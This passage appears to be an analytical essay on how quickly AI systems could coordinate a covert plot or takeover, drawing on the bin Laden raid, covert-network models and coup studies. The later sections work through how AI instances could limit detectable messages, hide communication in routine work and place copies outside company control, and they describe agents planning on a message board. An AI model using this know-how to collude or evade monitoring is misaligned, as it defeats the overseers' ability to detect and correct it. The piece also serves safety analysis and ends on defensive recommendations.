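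The CIA spent much of that time trying to find out who lived in the house. Its analysts could see a tall man, whom they called the Pacer, walking around the courtyard, but they never proved that he was bin Laden. They reviewed the evidence about 40 times. Even if each review and each of Obama's five meetings had taken a full day, they would have filled only about 45 of the roughly 240 days between early September and the order. The analysts also worked between reviews, so faster thinking would have saved more than those 45 days, but it could not have made the Pacer leave the compound.

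Obama told the CIA to learn more without alerting the people in the house. The agency's options included flying a miniature drone that looked like a bird and testing the local sewage for genetic markers. A doctor vaccinated children in the area in the hope of obtaining DNA from bin Laden's family. But most such checks raised the risk that bin Laden or Pakistani intelligence would realise what the CIA knew, just as each probe in the earlier example of the security staff might expose a group of AI systems.

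Choosing a method also took time. Obama rejected a joint operation with Pakistan because he doubted Pakistan would keep the secret. He shelved a drone strike because it might not kill bin Laden and would leave no proof of who had died. Bombers could have destroyed the compound, but would also have killed about 20 women and children. On 29 March he ordered a full rehearsal of a helicopter raid. After a discussion on 19 April of what might go wrong, he added two helicopters with 24 more commandos. The rehearsal probably counts as part of the decision, since Obama had not yet committed to the raid.

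### Doubt that more time might not remove

After half a year of work, the advisers still disagreed widely. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 95%. Most people said about 80%, the CIA's deputy director said 60%, and a few said 30% or 40%. Obama concluded that the chance was about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that President Obama should have combined his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is about 69%, and the lowest figure deserved less weight because it came from analysts told to be sceptical. The advisers probably all knew the main evidence and differed in how they interpreted it. Copies of one AI model would probably have given much more similar estimates and agreed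 sooner, but their agreement would not have made the evidence any stronger.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also recommend asking how far an estimate could move if the decision-maker waited. In one of their examples, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70% now and will be 60%, 70% or 80% after another month. A president willing to act on anything above 55% would gain nothing by waiting. In another, the chance is also 70%, but there is a 15% chance that waiting a month would reveal that he is somewhere else. Waiting might well be worthwhile to avoid a pointless raid. They suggest that by April 2011 the CIA may have tried nearly everything it could, and that Obama would have learned little by waiting longer.

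Delay was also more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew. The two brothers who had hidden bin Laden for eight years were exhausted. According to the CIA's *Minutes and Years*, papers from the house show that he had agreed to move by September 2011 and let others take over from them. If Obama had waited another five months, the commandos might have found the house empty. Obama did worry about leaks, since several hundred government employees had by then been briefed on the intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations gives this as one reason he acted without firmer proof.

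Secrecy gave Obama those eight months. Until December, only six people in the White House knew about the compound. Allison compares the raid with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's national security adviser expected the news to leak within a week. Kennedy gave himself five days, and later said that if he had had to choose in the first 48 hours, he would have ordered an air strike instead of a blockade.

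Keeping the circle small also probably delayed some of the planning, because the commander who planned the raid joined only that winter and Gates joined later still. Allison thinks that with more advisers, Obama might have found a way to avoid humiliating Pakistan's army.

The eight months therefore reflect how long Obama was willing to wait for evidence more than how slowly his advisers thought. Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missiles from the start and took less than a week to decide, although he was also under far more pressure to act.

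### Why fewer links slow a group

Obama limited how many people knew the secret. Criminals and terrorists also limit which members talk to each other.

The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied a case from the 1950s in which American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly fixed their prices. The case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. Baker and Faulkner used records of the case to work out who had communicated with whom in three conspiracies, over switchgear, transformers and turbines.

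Fixing the price of switchgear or transformers required little information. In laboratory experiments, small groups usually solve simple problems fastest by sending all information through one person, but the conspirators in those two markets used decentralised networks, which were less efficient but easier to conceal. Turbines were more complicated to price, and the conspiracy to fix their prices was more centralised. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment shaped the networks more than efficiency did, but that members still had to exchange enough information to make the scheme work.

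How much a group gives up for safety may depend on how soon it has to act. The criminologist Carlo Morselli and colleagues compared a drug-importing network in Montreal, which the police had wiretapped, with the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Traffickers need regular income, so they have to communicate often despite the risk. Terrorists preparing a single attack can wait, so they can use fewer contacts and slower messages. However, Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, dispute the idea that all trafficking groups put profit first. A group of AI systems planning one decisive move would still resemble the terrorists more than the traffickers, and could communicate slowly if it did not expect to lose its chance.

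Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. They developed it further in *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2011), which measures secrecy as the share of the group that survives, on average, when one member is exposed. In the model, an exposed member gives away all their direct contacts, and members with more contacts are more likely to be exposed. For a group of *n* members with *m* links, in which member *i* has *dᵢ* contacts,

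secrecy = the sum over all members of (*dᵢ* + 1)/(2*m* + *n*) × (*n* − 1 − *dᵢ*)/*n*.

The fraction (*dᵢ* + 1)/(2*m* + *n*) is the chance that member *i* is the one exposed, and (*n* − 1 − *dᵢ*)/*n* is the share of the group that remains afterwards. The model measures ease of communication as one divided by the average number of steps between two members. The best network is the one with the highest product of secrecy and ease of communication. For ten members, the formulas give these results:

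| Network | Average steps between members | Share that survives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| A central member, with the others also linked in a ring | 1.6 | 47% | 0.29 |
| A central member only | 1.8 | 51% | 0.29 |
| A ring, in which each member knows two others | 2.8 | 70% | 0.25 |

The ring protects the most members, but news takes five steps to reach the far side. That would take five weeks if the conspirators dared to meet only once a week, or 40 minutes if they were AI instances that passed on messages every eight minutes, about the rate at which the July agents first posted. In a ring of 1,000 instances, news would take up to 500 steps, or almost three days at the same rate. A central member would cut this to two steps, or 16 minutes, but exposing that member would destroy the group.

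A hidden group may have to do without a leader who would help it decide quickly. Husslage, Lindelauf and Hamers (2012), in *Leaderless Covert Networks*, found that the near-optimal networks in their model have no clear leader, and that the group behind the 2002 Bali bombing followed the same pattern. The result weakens when some members communicate much more than others. Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, found that either a hierarchy or separate cells can be the best way for criminals to share information.

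### Coups: long preparation and a short open phase

People who plan a coup have to persuade outsiders to join them or stand aside. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to end up on the same side as most others.

Suppose each of 100 officers will back whichever side they expect the majority to back. If they all expect 45 officers to support the coup, none will, but if a broadcast convinces them that 55 will support it, they all will. Singh therefore advises plotters, in effect, to seize a radio or television station and announce that they have already won, without spending time on their reasons.

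Beliefs like these can change within hours. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. In the early afternoon, the plotters' claim that the whole army was with them influenced many officers. By late afternoon, the radio had announced that Hitler was alive, and even some supporters were deserting. A revolt by junior officers in Tokyo in February 1936 lasted four days, partly because senior generals wanted to avoid fighting in the city.

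The secret phase can last far longer. Some of the German plotters had wanted to remove Hitler since 1938. This phase can be slow partly because plotters cannot safely ask officers which side they would take. If each officer they approached had a 2% chance of reporting them, the chance of exposure would be about even after 35 approaches. Plotters can sound people out slowly, starting with those they trust most, or act without knowing who will join. It is hard to measure how long this phase usually lasts, because plots that fall apart in secret rarely enter the records.

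Critics doubt parts of Singh's theory. Orbach points out that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and argues that ideology can matter a lot. In Tokyo, the revolt was doomed once the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey's failed 2016 coup, the rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdogan still reached the public through an aide's phone. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that in one of Singh's own cases, loyal officers simply arrested the plotters. These objections are about who wins, so they don't affect the contrast between slow preparation and a fast open phase.

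The open phase takes hours mostly because bystanders need time to choose a side, since the plotters have already committed themselves. Even a unified group of AI systems would face this delay if it needed outsiders to stand aside.

### Would AI systems need less time to plot?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group of people might seize power with AI systems more capable than the best human experts. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to help. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them, and could develop weapons without human staff who might alert the public. The leader could then skip much of the slow work of finding supporters. Davidson and colleagues also expect such systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

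Even so, some of the plots they describe would take a long time. In one, a company's chief executive has AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to the next, and so on until an army puts some of these systems in charge of weapons. Faster thinking might speed up the design of each generation, but the chief executive would still have to wait for the army to trust and deploy the systems.

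A conspiracy among AI systems alone would avoid some human weaknesses. Copies would not get tired of hiding, the way the brothers in Abbottabad did. They might also have less reason to fear betrayal. If each of 35 officers has a 2% chance of reporting a plot, the risks add up because the officers decide separately. Copies of one model are likely to react alike, so if one keeps the secret, the others probably will too, and approaching 35 copies might be little riskier than approaching one. In the July 2026 incident, a few agents considered alerting people but none did. The similarity could also work against a conspiracy. If the model was inclined to report such plans, the first copy to hear of one would probably expose it.

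AI systems would find it harder than people to communicate in secret. Human plotters can talk on a walk and leave no record, while messages between AI instances usually pass through computers that a company controls. The company can store these messages and search them months later, so a message that nobody notices today may still expose the group.

Suppose each message has a 0.1% chance of exposing the group, and 100 instances want to compare their views. If 99 of them each send a message to a central instance and receive a reply, they need 198 messages, and the chance of exposure is 18%. If each instance writes separately to every other, they need 9,900 messages, and exposure is almost certain. Lindelauf and colleagues similarly find that, for groups whose members are all equally likely to be exposed, a central member is best when outsiders are likely to detect communication, and letting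 everyone talk to everyone is best when detection is unlikely.

Even with a central instance, ten rounds of discussion would raise the chance of exposure to 86%. The group would have to settle for a shorter discussion or find a safer way to communicate, which might be slow. If it could pass messages safely only once a day, hidden in a routine batch of work, each round would take two days, one to collect views and one to send out replies. Even if the instances thought in seconds, ten rounds would take 20 days, as long as they would take a committee of people that met every other day.

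Exposure would also do more damage than in the covert-network model, where a group loses the exposed member and that member's contacts. A company that discovered one hostile copy could search the records of all the others and pause every copy it runs, including those that had never exchanged a message with the hostile one. Arranging the copies in a ring would then slow them down without protecting them. They would do better to send as few messages as possible, or to get some copies onto computers outside the company's control before discussing anything else.

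These disadvantages apply only if people use the powers they have. Nobody read the July agents' message board in time, although it was full of plans. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader bent on seizing power might remove many of the safeguards. They add that if the leader's AI systems were secretly misaligned, those systems might later take power for themselves. Until then, the leader would be helping to hide the systems.

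Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties and making security strong enough to withstand a company's own executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. A plot would then probably have to include models from different companies, which would be less likely to react alike than copies of one model. Like officers before a coup, each model would have to find out whether it could trust the others before revealing its goal.
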